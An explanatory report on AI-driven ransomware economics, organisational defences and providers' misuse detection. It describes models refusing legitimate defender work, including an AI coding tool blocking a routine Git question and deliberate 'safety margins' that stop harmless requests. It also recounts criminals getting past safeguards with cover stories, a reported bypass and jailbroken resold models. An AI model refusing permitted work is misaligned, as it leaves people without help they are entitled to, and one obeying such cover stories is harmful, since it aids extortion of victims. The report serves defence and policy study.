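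McArdle's forecast that simple access to networks will lose value follows more directly from cheaper break-ins. If access sells for less, an attempted attack costs less even for criminals who never use AI. But access brokers' customers also pay to save time and avoid setting up tools, so demand could last longer than expected from the technology alone.

He also forecasts that selling stolen data will grow alongside extortion, because AI can sort a large theft into valuable sets that are easier to sell. Income from these sales would not depend on whether the victim pays. If each attempt costs $5,000 and has a 5% chance of success, the data from each successful intrusion would have to sell for $100,000 to cover the costs without any ransom. If each attempt costs $500, $10,000 would be enough. A criminal who could sell the data for that much would not need to negotiate, and any ransom would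 be extra income. The person who attacked South Korean banks with ARTEX was apparently looking for buyers for stolen data.

### Banning payment

Governments cannot easily raise the cost of an attempt, but they can try to reduce q, the chance that a victim pays. In the invented example, cutting the cost of an attempt from $5,000 to $500 lowered the smallest worthwhile ransom from $420,000 to $60,000. To bring that minimum back to $420,000, the share of victims who pay would have to fall from 25% to 2.5%. If nobody paid, no demand would be large enough to cover the costs.

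In 2023, Interpol and 46 countries pledged that bodies under the authority of national governments should not pay ransoms, according to a British ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Cybercrime*.

Britain now plans to go further and ban ransom payments by the whole public sector, including schools, councils and hospitals, and by operators of critical infrastructure such as power stations and transport hubs. The plan, announced on 3 December 2026, aims to make these organisations less attractive targets by removing the prospect of a payment, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026). In the UK government's 2025 consultation, which drew 273 responses, about three-quarters of respondents supported such a ban.

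The ban is not yet law. It depends on a forthcoming National Security Bill, and the government has dropped or weakened other parts of its original plan. According to *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026), that plan would have required victims outside the banned sectors to tell officials before paying, so that the government could block payments that broke sanctions. Under the version announced in December, medium and large organisations must report an attack within 72 hours but need to disclose a payment only after making it. Paying a sanctioned criminal is already illegal in Britain, though the authorities opened their first investigation into a suspected breach of cyber sanctions only this year.

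In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said that the UK's ban on ransomware payments would also have "national security exemptions", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Ransomware Payment Ban to Come with Exemptions*. Exemptions could spare the country a disaster, but they might also encourage criminals to cause enough damage for a victim to qualify.

Critics mainly object that a partial ban will move attacks elsewhere. *Ransomware bans won’t stop ransomware. Resilience might*, a Computer Weekly opinion article written before the December announcement, argues that criminals will turn to private companies, suppliers and smaller firms with weaker defences. Cheaper attacks make this more plausible because more of those firms would be profitable to attack.

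Other experts doubt that the ban would influence which victims criminals choose at all, since most attackers take whatever access they can find. Martin notes that the government will not publish a full list of critical infrastructure operators, so criminals may not know which victims are legally allowed to pay. A government spokesperson did not answer when asked how the ban could deter criminals who lack this information.

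These two objections partly conflict. Criminals can redirect their attacks only if they know whom the ban covers. They will certainly recognise a hospital or a school, but perhaps not a small energy supplier. A gang that breaks in before it knows who the victim is might drop a hospital and have its negotiators work on a private company it has already entered. The hospital would still have been broken into, but it might escape the worst of the attack.

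For attackers who do not choose their victims in advance, the ban would reduce income only slightly. Suppose it covers one in ten of the organisations they break into. The chance of payment falls from 25% to 22.5%, and the smallest worthwhile ransom rises from $60,000 to about $64,000. A ban on all payments would have a much larger effect, but it would also stop a private company from buying a decryption key that might save it from bankruptcy. Neither ban would prevent criminals from selling stolen data.

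The targeted payment ban could still protect hospitals and councils from gangs that choose their victims, which may be reason enough to adopt it. To help firms outside the ban, the Cabinet Office promises £90 million for small and medium-sized businesses. But small businesses will not have to report attacks, and just over 300 businesses reported them voluntarily in the past year. If cheaper attacks and the ban both push criminals toward small firms, Britain's new reporting system will miss many victims.

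## Which defences still work for organisations?

AI agents may expose more small firms to attack, but most attacks still exploit weaknesses that organisations already know how to fix. According to *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from CISA, America's cybersecurity agency, tools such as ARTEX let attackers hit more organisations and try more routes into each, but don't change their techniques or the flaws they look for. When it issued the alert, CISA had already responded to many intrusions of this kind at federal agencies, local governments and operators of critical infrastructure.

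Britain's NCSC holds the same view, as the title of its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* suggests. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, some of which knocked services offline. The agents were running common security tools that gave attackers no new abilities. The cloud security specialist Vehent (2026) points out in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* that the autumn's ARTEX campaigns did not need the best models. They ran on mid-tier open-weight ones and used no previously unknown flaws.

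Familiar weaknesses have nevertheless become more dangerous for little-known organisations. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce and focused on valuable targets, while everyone else faced only crude automated scans. Zorz (2026) reports in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* that obscurity no longer offers protection, because agents make it practical to examine a small firm's forgotten web pages and old code. Roth recommends "defensive minimalism", which means limiting what an attacker can reach to what people need for their jobs.

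### When an intrusion takes hours

The FBI's *Decide Before the Warning Arrives*, a guide for organisations, cites several measurements of how fast intruders work. One security company found that criminal intruders in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to move beyond the first system they reached. In the fastest quarter of another company's cases that year, intruders were stealing data after 72 minutes. ARTEX did not exist then, so nearly all of these intrusions must have happened without a free attack framework, which means speed was already a problem before agents made it worse.

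The FBI's figure of under three hours to reach administrator-level access comes from attacks that used ARTEX. Even if such speed is rare, an organisation has to plan for it, because an intrusion that starts at two in the morning could be over before anyone arrives at work.

Roth observes that an alert can arrive in seconds, but the decision to take an important system offline can still take an hour. If a theft takes 72 minutes, a team that needs an hour to decide has 12 minutes to notice the intruder and understand what is happening. Controls that need nobody's attention, such as those that stop a stolen password from opening the payroll system, therefore become more valuable because they work however quickly the attacker moves.

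### Login and access

Phishing-resistant login uses a cryptographic key stored on a phone, a computer or a small physical device. The key works only with the genuine website, so an employee fooled by a perfect copy cannot give it away. A code sent by text message is weaker because the employee can type it into the fake site. Phishing-resistant login mainly makes it harder for attackers to get into the network. It also makes it harder for them to spread, because passwords they collect inside will not open the accounts it protects.

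It doesn't protect the accounts that programs use to log in to one another. In the ConnectWise attack, hackers spent five days in October trying passwords on 327 accounts at eight organisations and failed more than 151,000 times, according to Todd, in *FBI ARTEX Alert*. They then got in with stolen credentials for ConnectWise applications that customers had already approved, which didn't require a person to log in. Microsoft records application logins separately from user logins, so a team that watched only its employees' logins could have missed the intrusion.

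In December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) recommended replacing permanent machine credentials with short-lived ones that permit only a specific task. The narrow permission probably matters more than the short lifetime. A credential that expires in an hour is useless to a criminal who buys it a week later, but an agent that finds it may need only a few minutes to use it. The FBI lists the use of newly discovered credentials among the signs of an agent.

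Narrow permissions are an example of least privilege, the practice of giving each person and program only the access the job requires. This limits an attacker's ability to spread through a network and then steal and encrypt data. In JADEPUFFER, a database server that accepted connections only from the programs that needed it could have blocked the agent, even though the agent had the administrator's password.

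Least privilege can also make it harder for extortionists to decide how much to demand, because they look for insurance policies and bank statements, which few employees need to see. But organisations have to update permissions whenever someone's job changes, and at least one person must always have administrator access.

### Patching and exposed systems

Attackers begin scanning for a newly announced software flaw about 15 minutes after the announcement, according to research the FBI cites in its guide. Scanning is not breaking in, but no organisation can install every update that quickly. The NCSC's *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'* also warns organisations to expect a surge in updates that address decades of neglected weaknesses.

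Organisations can patch faster if they have fewer systems to patch. Criminals who start by scanning for exposed systems won't find one that can't be reached from the internet, so keeping a system offline disrupts their choice of targets as well as their attempts to get in. CISA advises organisations to consider removing a vulnerable system if they can't update it soon.

Because agents can chain minor weaknesses together, the FBI recommended in its December warning that organisations first fix any weakness on a path to critical systems or sensitive data, whatever its severity rating. This takes more thought than sorting weaknesses by severity, because someone has to know where those paths are.

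Vendor patches do not fix an organisation's own mistakes. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck told Todd that when a team leaves a password in code it wrote itself, "no vendor ships a patch for it". He recommends giving every exposed application a named owner and testing it regularly. Named owners matter because ARTEX is good at finding systems that nobody feels responsible for.

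### Separating the network

Network separation puts barriers between parts of an organisation's network, so that an intruder on the reception computer cannot reach the medical records. This limits how much the attacker can steal or encrypt.

The 3AM attacker linked the British schools' separate account directories, which shows that an intruder with enough privileges can remove a barrier that exists only as a setting. A physical barrier, or one that different administrators control, is harder to remove.

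Defences on individual machines have also stopped agents from spreading. In November, the FBI described attackers using ARTEX who tried several ways to reach the servers that control a company's accounts. Endpoint protection, software that blocks suspicious activity on each computer, stopped these attempts. The attackers also listed the Windows machines that lacked one such product. An agent can keep searching for unprotected machines, so a company that protects 95% of its machines may get much less than 95% of the benefit.

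### Slowing the theft of data

Stealing data in bulk means copying far more of it than most legitimate users ever do. Vehent cites reports that the attackers in South Korea found online services that returned sensitive details, worked out which customer identifiers were valid and repeated their requests in bulk. He recommends strict authorisation on the server, so that the bank checks on every request whether the user may see that record.

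A limit on the number of requests helps when that check fails. If a portal released at most 100 customer records an hour to any one user, copying 40,000 records (about the number Yegaram Savings Bank lost) would take more than two weeks instead of an afternoon. An attacker with many accounts could go faster, but opening or stealing them takes effort and makes detection more likely. CISA also advises checking whether a system's outgoing traffic is unusual for that system.

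Such limits work best for databases and worst for embarrassing documents, because an extortionist may need only a few damaging files, and a limit low enough to stop someone copying ten files would also stop staff from working. An organisation can fully protect an old file only by deleting it before an attack.

### Backups

Backups let an organisation restore locked systems, which weakens the attacker's position in the negotiation. The FBI's guide recommends keeping them offline and immutable, meaning that nobody can alter or delete them for a set period. An attacker with an administrator's password can often destroy a backup that stays connected. The 3AM attacker tried to contact a school's backup software, and the product involved in the ConnectWise attack was a cloud backup service.

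An organisation also has to test its backups by restoring from them. A copy may be incomplete, or may take three weeks to restore when the business can survive only one week without its systems. The test should start with the systems that everything else depends on, such as the directory of user accounts, because restored files are of little use if nobody can log in.

AI agents are another reason for organisations to keep good backups. If more inexperienced criminals rely on agents that lose the encryption key, as in JADEPUFFER, more victims may be unable to recover their data even if they pay.

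Backups don't protect against extortion over stolen data. Other controls have to prevent or limit the theft, and once attackers have the data, the victim has no technical way to get it back.

### Watching for unusual behaviour

Security software has traditionally looked for malicious programs, which doesn't work well when attackers bring few of their own. Bitdefender's *2025 Cybersecurity Assessment* (2025) reports that 84% of major attacks used tools already present on the victim's systems. In the 3AM attack, which was typical, Baciu found four of the five most abused built-in tools from Bitdefender's study. Bitdefender's 84% is unrelated to the identical figure from Semperis, which concerned AI.

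Martin Zugec of Bitdefender wrote in The Hacker News (2025) that the company examined about 700,000 security incidents and 90 days of records of how its customers normally used built-in tools. Of the incidents it rated high-severity, 84% involved a built-in tool. The figure was 85% in a separate set of cases from its monitoring service. Bitdefender did the analysis to support a product that restricts such tools, but the result is easy to believe. Zugec quotes the leader of the Black Basta ransomware gang as saying that with standard utilities, "we won't be detected".

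Blocking the tools outright is impractical. Bitdefender found PowerShell, which automates tasks in Windows, active on 73% of all the machines, partly because ordinary business programs run it in the background. The company had expected to find it mainly on administrators' computers. Blocking PowerShell everywhere would break those programs, and flagging every use would produce constant alerts.

Monitoring by behaviour therefore looks for particular actions, preferably ones that are common in attacks and rare in normal work. The new links between the schools' directories are a good example, and Baciu points out that an alert for such a change takes little effort to handle. A school might get one alert in several years, and one phone call to its IT staff would show whether the change was legitimate.

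Defenders can also detect agents by their speed. CISA recommends watching for bursts of activity and disabled security tools, and the FBI's December warning adds failed requests that are changed and resent within moments. An attacker could tell an agent to slow down, but that would make it much less dangerous. Names and addresses are less reliable clues. The FBI published many addresses linked to attacks, but cautioned that some may since have passed to innocent users. No sign is certain on its own, so Vehent recommends combining several weak ones.

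A decoy is a fake server, file or password that no employee has any reason to touch, so almost any use of it is suspicious and false alarms should be rare. An agent that tries every password it finds seems especially likely to try a planted one, and the JADEPUFFER agent apparently acted on text that somebody had left for intruders. But a decoy detects only an attacker who finds it, usually after a break-in, and there seems to be no public measurement of how much decoys reduce losses. They make more sense as a cheap addition to other alarms than as a replacement.

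### Containment and its cost

Detecting an attack helps only if the organisation responds in time. Cisco Talos warns that attack frameworks can work too fast for people to identify an attack, assess it and react before it succeeds. It calls containment and a well-tested response plan imperative, and suggests that defenders use AI to respond faster. In its December warning, the FBI goes further and recommends automating basic measures, such as cancelling stolen credentials and isolating affected machines, and having staff review them afterwards.

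Automatic measures will sometimes affect legitimate users. If a hospital group's software checks 10,000 logins a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand, it will produce about 300 false alarms a month, probably many more than the number of real intrusions. Making each flagged person log in again would take perhaps a few hours of staff time, but disconnecting the prescription system in response to these alarms would do more damage than most criminal attacks.

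The FBI advises starting with narrow protections that are easy to reverse. An organisation should test each one, name the person who can undo it and set a time for reviewing it. The person responsible for an essential service should decide on any action that could interrupt it. They should write down in advance when they would shut the service down, for instance if data theft is in progress. Someone else must be able to decide if that person can't be reached. In some industrial systems, a sudden stop is dangerous and a restricted mode is safer.

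The two pieces of FBI advice, to automate containment and to let people decide, are compatible if software may isolate a laptop but not an emergency department. People still make the decision about the laptop by setting the rule weeks earlier, when there is no intruder in the network. This seems sensible, because wrongly isolating a whole service does far more harm than wrongly isolating one machine.

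Blocking an account may also fail to remove the attacker. Someone who is already logged in can often stay logged in after the organisation changes the password, so the FBI recommends practising with a test account to check that its open sessions end. Responders also need to preserve evidence. Todd reports that the FBI advised ConnectWise's customers against deleting the affected applications as a first step, because this would also delete the settings and traces inside them.

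### How much do the controls reduce losses?

There is much more advice about controls than measurement of how well they work. CISA lists its measures without estimating how much any of them would reduce extortion losses. Most of the evidence that they stop agents comes from individual incidents, such as the attacks that endpoint protection blocked. Those incidents show that a control can work, but not how often it does.

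Insurers could help show which defences work, because they know which controls their customers claim to have and how much those customers later lose. Simply comparing losses between firms with and without a control would mislead, though. A firm that buys physical login keys probably also patches faster and employs better staff, so its lower losses would not all be due to the keys. The most useful comparison would follow similar firms before and after an insurer required a control of only some of them.

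The break-even calculation for criminals suggests that better defences deter less when attempts are cheap. With the same invented numbers as before, a control that halves an attacker's chance of success raises the smallest worthwhile ransom from $420,000 to $820,000 if an attempt costs $5,000, but only from $24,000 to $28,000 if it costs $50. Criminals with cheap agents therefore have little reason to give up on a better-defended firm, so its controls must be able to stop repeated attempts.

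Stronger models may also make the familiar controls less reliable. GPT-6.2 Astra's success against the hardened Zero Energy network suggests that organisations should plan for intruders who get past the first barriers, with rapid containment and backups that intruders can't reach. The result doesn't show that hardening is useless, because the test conditions favoured the model.

### What a school, clinic or small firm can do

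A small organisation cannot monitor its network all night, and it may not be able to hire help after an attack because incident responders are in short supply. It needs defences that work without anyone on duty.

Offline backups are a sensible first step because they help however the attacker got in. Phishing-resistant login comes next, starting with administrators and with email, which can often be used to reset other passwords. The third step is an inventory of the organisation's equipment, which takes little more than time and usually turns up something that can be switched off. The security researcher John Hammond argued on the FBI podcast *Ahead of the Threat* that a basic inventory can be the most important step of all, and that not every user needs full access.

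Most small organisations pay an outside company to run their systems. The FBI's guide suggests asking this provider which threats it blocks by itself, which it only reports and what it will never do without permission. Asking is free and can reveal a serious problem. A clinic might learn, for example, that its provider sends night-time warnings to a mailbox nobody reads. Attackers can also get in through the provider, as ConnectWise's customers discovered, so it should have only the access its work requires.

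The FBI also proposes a small exercise that a school could finish in a week. Staff choose one service people depend on, such as the portal where parents pay for meals, and two protections they already have. They trigger each protection, check that it works, and then make a payment to confirm that the portal still works. The exercise will also show whether anyone knows how to undo the protections.

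Some outside help is free. CISA scans for exposed systems, but only for American government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that the FBI may already hold decryption keys for some kinds of ransomware and can send response teams to some victims, in person or remotely. A small firm cannot count on getting either. A key also doesn't stop criminals from leaking stolen files, and ransomware that an AI agent has just written is less likely to have a known key.

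With these measures, an attack that would have closed a small school for a month could instead disrupt it for a week, though the school would still not be as secure as a bank. A clinic that has practised working on paper for a day can also disconnect its systems sooner, which may be the most valuable decision it makes during an attack.

### Controls against the eight stages

The table omits the last of the eight stages, collecting the money, because no control inside an organisation stops a criminal from doing so once the victim has paid.

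| Control | Stages it can interrupt | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer systems on the internet | Choosing targets; getting in | Customers and staff need some systems online |
| Phishing-resistant login | Getting in; spreading | Does not cover programs' accounts or sessions already open |
| Fast patching | Getting in; spreading | No help with stolen credentials or faults in the organisation's own code |
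| Least privilege | Spreading; taking data; locking systems; setting the demand | Somebody must still have an administrator's powers |
| Network separation | Spreading; taking data; locking systems | A powerful intruder can remove some barriers |
| Limits on bulk data export | Taking data | A few damaging files may be enough for extortion |
| Offline, tested backups | Locking systems; negotiating | No protection against publication of stolen data |
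| Behaviour monitoring and decoys | Getting in; spreading; taking data; locking systems | Useful only if a response follows in time |
| Automatic containment | Spreading; taking data; locking systems | False alarms interrupt legitimate work |

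## What can AI providers detect and stop?

The company that runs an AI model can sometimes stop an attack before it reaches anyone, whereas an organisation can defend only its own network. Every request to Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini passes through the provider's computers, where software and staff can examine it. Misuse detection, the provider's work to find and stop harmful use, is most effective against criminals who rely on a leading company's model and ask for something plainly criminal. Criminals who run an open-weight model on their own computers avoid most of this detection.

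### From a single request to a whole account

Providers train their models to refuse harmful requests. A refusal takes effect immediately and needs no staff. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a group based in China that used Gemini several days a week to fix code and do research for its intrusions. Gemini refused to build tools that broke Google's rules. But the group kept using Gemini, presumably because the permitted help was useful.

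Classifiers are separate AI systems that check requests and replies, so they can catch harmful material even when the model fails to refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several that work together. A fast one scans every conversation for content related to hacking or dangerous biology and passes what it finds to a slower model, which blocks the reply if it belongs to a forbidden category. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it produces text. If their pattern suggests that harmful output is coming, the system pauses the reply until another check has judged it. SC Media reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has a two-stage system that also begins with activations.

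A classifier can still miss a request that contains nothing suspicious. Google found malware it named HONESTCUE, which requested code from Gemini and used that code to install more malware. The request was harmless on its own, and only someone who knew its source could have recognised the danger.

Reviewing an account's activity as a whole can reveal a purpose that no single message does. If an account shows enough warning signs, such as repeated attempts to combine software flaws into an attack, OpenAI runs a closer automated review, and sometimes a person examines the account too. OpenAI can then restrict the account, invite the user to apply for vetted access, or ban them. GPT-6 Astra also has a stricter setting for accounts that seem risky, in which it refuses most work that could serve either attack or defence.

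Account review takes time, and the riskiest accounts that Guru and colleagues studied often looked ordinary. Anthropic is therefore developing ways to recognise how people use agents, for instance by looking for long sequences in which the model selects each step itself. Companies that use agents to test their own networks will produce the same sequences, so someone still has to find out who the user is.

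Identity checks can establish who a user is and whom they work for, which a conversation cannot, but they are hard to do quickly. On 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

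A person whose account is banned may return with another one. OpenAI (2025) banned accounts that seemed to belong to Russian-speaking criminal groups developing malware, and connected the activity to one operator who managed several accounts. A ban still interrupts the work, and it is harder to get around where opening a new account requires a new identity.

Providers also share information, because each sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that the people it investigates combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different stages. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian operation that OpenAI investigated after a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI later passed further signs of the operation to other companies and the authorities. Google also connected a person's use of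 Gemini with a phishing campaign. The person used Gemini to look for particular email accounts, which alone might have passed for ordinary research, and soon afterwards sent phishing messages to all of them.

### After GTG-2002

After banning the accounts behind the GTG-2002 campaign, Anthropic built a classifier tailored to such activity and added a new detection method, according to its August 2025 announcement. By June 2026, safeguards on its most capable models automatically blocked requests for prohibited work such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, Guru and colleagues report. Automatic blocking is an important change because a ban comes only after an investigator has found the account, and by then the criminal may have attacked many victims.

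These measures did not end extortion with Claude, since Anthropic described further cases in September 2026. Its bans also cannot be used to tell whether detection is improving. Among the 832 accounts in Guru and colleagues' study, the share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. Criminals may have become more dangerous, but Guru and colleagues accept that part of the rise may be due to Anthropic getting better at finding the dangerous ones.

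Google similarly disables the accounts and cloud projects involved, then uses what it learns to improve its classifiers and Gemini's refusals. Anthropic has also promised to tell the US government quickly about significant patterns of misuse and to send it threat reports before publishing them.

### What the published rates measure

OpenAI and Anthropic have published a few relevant figures. OpenAI's are in *Path to Astra* (2026) and the GPT-5.6 system card. One of Anthropic's is in its post on redeploying Fable 5, and The Hacker News (2026) reports the other. There seems to be no comparable figure for Gemini.

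| Model | What the company measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Requests designed to trick the model into helping with hacking that it refused | 91.5%, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-5.6 | Dangerous hacking examples that the classifiers flagged | 80.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Uses of one reported way past the safeguards that a new classifier blocked | Over 99% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Sessions in which a safeguard passed a request to a weaker model | Under 5% |

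None of these is the share of real criminals a company stops. Nobody can calculate that share, because nobody knows how many go unnoticed.

The 80.6% is probably too low for everyday requests, because OpenAI deliberately filled the test with difficult cases. Some came from real users, some came from OpenAI's investigators, and some were artificial. The same system flagged 94.8% of dangerous examples in biology. The gap may reflect a difference in the difficulty of the two tests, but hacking may also be harder to judge because attackers and defenders do much of the same work.

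A detection rate for single examples is also a poor guide to how often whole attacks succeed. Suppose an extortionist must make three dangerous requests and the system catches each with a probability of 80.6%. If the three results were independent, the system would miss all three in fewer than one attack in 100. In practice they are not independent, because whatever made the system miss the first request may well make it miss the others.

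Outside tests of providers' safeguards have given mixed results. In a test by one of Anthropic's partners, Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful requests for help with cyberattacks, even when the partner tried 30 publicly known ways of tricking it. But the test used single requests, and real attacks involve many. Britain's AI Security Institute got past GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round of testing, although it had inside information that a real attacker would lack. Four private firms that tested GPT-6 Astra found no serious way past its safeguards, but OpenAI's own automated searches found some, which the company then worked to close. In records that Cisco Talos recovered from criminals and other users, providers' safeguards often failed.

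Less information is available about false alarms. The under-5% figure for Fable 5 includes requests its safeguards were right to block, so the false-alarm rate must be lower. But the safeguards could still seriously disrupt one profession. If security work made up 2% of all sessions, they could interrupt every security session and the overall figure could still be below 5%. OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 include the 80.6% figure but no false-alarm rate.

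Even a low false-alarm rate can affect many people, because criminals are rare among users. Suppose one session in 10,000 is criminal, and a classifier catches 80% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. In a million sessions, it would catch 80 criminal sessions and flag almost 10,000 innocent ones. Banning everyone the classifier flagged would mostly ban honest customers, so a provider also needs slower reviews.

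### When a tester and a criminal ask for the same thing

Some requests are easy to classify. According to Anthropic's post on Fable 5's safeguards, the classifiers should block attempts to create or improve ransomware and other malware, and any removal of stolen data. They should allow ordinary defence, such as installing updates, reading logs, investigating an attack and taking malware apart to see how it works.

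Penetration testing is much harder to classify. A tester hired by a bank tries to get into its network, gain higher privileges and move from machine to machine, just as an extortionist would. Anthropic writes that the two differ only in context, meaning who is doing the work and with whose permission. Users can lie about this context. The GTG-2002 operator gave Claude a cover story, and a Chinese state-backed group told Gemini that it was doing security research. A real researcher could truthfully have said the same. Better classifiers can't fully solve this dual-use problem, because the text of a request may not show who the user is or whether they have permission.

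Anthropic blocks penetration testing on Fable 5 for everyone until it can limit such work to known users. It also blocks many requests that are probably harmless, a practice it calls a "safety margin". A wider margin makes a dangerous request less likely to get through but stops more legitimate work. Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's margin wider than any earlier model's. The classifier that blocks over 99% of uses of one reported bypass also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming.

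The other approach is to check the person instead of the request. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that OpenAI shifted its emphasis in April from restricting what models can do toward verifying who gets the most sensitive abilities. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels of access the following month. The same request could be refused at the ordinary level and produce working code at a higher one.

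In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra with ordinary access completed only 2.4% of tasks that involved proving a flaw was exploitable. With Daybreak Blue, the company's access for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. For simulated attacks of the kind testers carry out, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Daybreak Blue still has some limits. Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of hacking requests that went beyond Daybreak Blue's intended purpose.

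Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels since October 2026. Individuals and organisations can apply for Defense Access, but only organisations can apply for Specialized Access or for Red Team Access, which is for those who test systems by attacking them. Applicants describe their work, prove who they are and promise certain security measures. Anthropic and the American government jointly review every new organisation that seeks Specialized Access. At all three levels, Anthropic prohibits extortion and any request that states a malicious purpose.

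Vetting also has weaknesses. A verified employee can turn criminal, and a real security company may have permission to test one network but not another. But vetting gives the provider a name, which a criminal has good reason to withhold. Anthropic also continues to monitor approved users and can withdraw their access.

### Stolen accounts and careless providers

Criminals can avoid identity checks by using somebody else's account. For example, attackers used ARTEX to steal businesses' keys to AI models, and requests made with those keys would have arrived under the businesses' names. Classifiers still examine these requests, and a sudden change in an account's behaviour may reveal the theft. But the provider may block the victim's account before it learns that the key was stolen.

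A vetted defender's account is especially worth stealing. OpenAI requires individuals who use Daybreak Blue to turn on extra account security. Anthropic will require phishing-resistant login for Defense Access from 15 December 2026 and will stop those users from connecting with the long-lived keys that thieves look for. In 2025, Anthropic also paid outside firms to watch black markets for leaked credentials and ways to bypass its safeguards.

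Some criminals reach a leading model through a middleman. Google investigated Xanthorox, an underground service that ran on commercial models whose safeguards its sellers had evaded, although they presented it as an independent AI model. This suggests that commercial models were still attractive to criminals in late 2025. Providers can block all of such a service's customers at once by cutting off its access to their models.

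Legitimate apps create a similar problem, because thousands of people may use a model through one company's account. OpenAI lets these companies label each user's requests, so that it can act against one person without shutting down the app, but it does not require them to. Criminals will look for a provider or reseller that does not check its users at all, and there seems to be no public comparison of how carefully the smaller ones check.

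### How long do closed models keep their lead?

An open-weight model comes with any refusal training its developer gave it, but not with the classifiers, account reviews or bans. The developer cannot monitor or recall downloaded copies, just as withdrawing ARTEX did not remove the copies people already had. A company that rents out an open-weight model on its own servers could add classifiers, but a criminal can choose another company or use private hardware.

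How much this limit matters depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The AI Security Institute estimated in 2025 that the gap was six to ten months. At that gap, an open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, between March and July 2027. These dates are not a forecast, because the gap has narrowed since that estimate and could widen again.

On some tasks, less capable models do as well as Fable 5. Anthropic found in June 2026 that several of them could identify the same software flaws that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify despite its safeguards. One was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company that has released earlier Kimi K2 models with open weights. Anthropic argued from this result that the failure of its safeguards had done little harm. That is fair, but the result also means that blocking such work on Fable 5 does not stop a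 criminal who uses Kimi. The test does not show that Kimi matches Fable 5 on harder problems.

Controls on the best models do little to protect a small firm with a neglected server, because attackers can already break into it with mid-tier open-weight models. They do more for well-defended organisations, because the models that can break into a hardened network are still mostly closed. The controls delay such attacks by months, and how much that delay helps depends on how many flaws defenders fix in the meantime. This is a strong argument for giving vetted defenders the best models early. The controls also deter criminals who find it easier to pay for a subscription than to set up their own model.

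### Privacy

To detect misuse, providers must examine what their customers type, and they must store it to review an account over time. The newsletter writer thezvi notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable came with a requirement to keep data for 30 days. Anthropic's vetted programme also requires data retention and, by default, lets people review conversations that its software has flagged.

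Asking a security company to let the provider keep records of its conversations is a serious demand. Those conversations may contain clients' private code and descriptions of unfixed flaws, which a thief could use to break into the clients' systems. The provider replies that without records it could judge only one request at a time and would miss the patterns that reveal a criminal. Both points are right, so the practical question is who should hold the records.

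Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. Until then, some organisations that already have an exemption for its most capable models can use the vetted programme without data retention. Large customers may find these terms acceptable, but independent researchers are less likely to qualify. Every exemption also leaves investigators with less evidence if a criminal gains access to an account.

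### Blocking the defenders

Providers' safeguards also block people who are trying to prevent attacks. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have encountered high refusal rates across the leading models. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026), Helton describes asking Claude Code about new settings in Git, the program developers use to track changes to code. Claude Code blocked the request as a possible violation and directed him to the vetting programme. This is one user's account of one question, but Anthropic and OpenAI both accept that their safeguards block legitimate work.

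Criminals can switch to an open-weight model when a closed one refuses, while an honest company may have rules against doing so or may need the best model available. Strict safeguards could therefore hinder defenders more than attackers.

The companies' main answer is vetted access, which works well for a security firm that applies in advance. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days, which is too slow for a clinic that has just discovered an intruder. The clinic may not need special access, since the classifiers are not meant to block the investigation of an attack, but Anthropic warns in its guidance that they may interrupt malware analysis. Approved users still encounter some refusals.

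Some defenders will not qualify for access. Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI restricts access in countries it considers high-risk. A hospital's security team in such a country may have to rely on the same open-weight models as its attackers.

Thezvi answers complaints about Fable 5 differently, arguing that Anthropic would not have released the model to the public without its safeguards. Those safeguards sent users to the weaker Opus 4.8 in about 5% of sessions, but users would otherwise have had Opus all the time. This argument is persuasive for most people, who gain a better model for nearly all their work, but less so for security specialists, whose work the safeguards are most likely to interrupt.

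Providers can reduce the conflict by making their classifiers more precise. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 produces fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, although its safeguards still trigger more readily than those of Opus 5. If providers published the rate of mistaken blocks for security work separately, defenders could judge how much of the problem remains.
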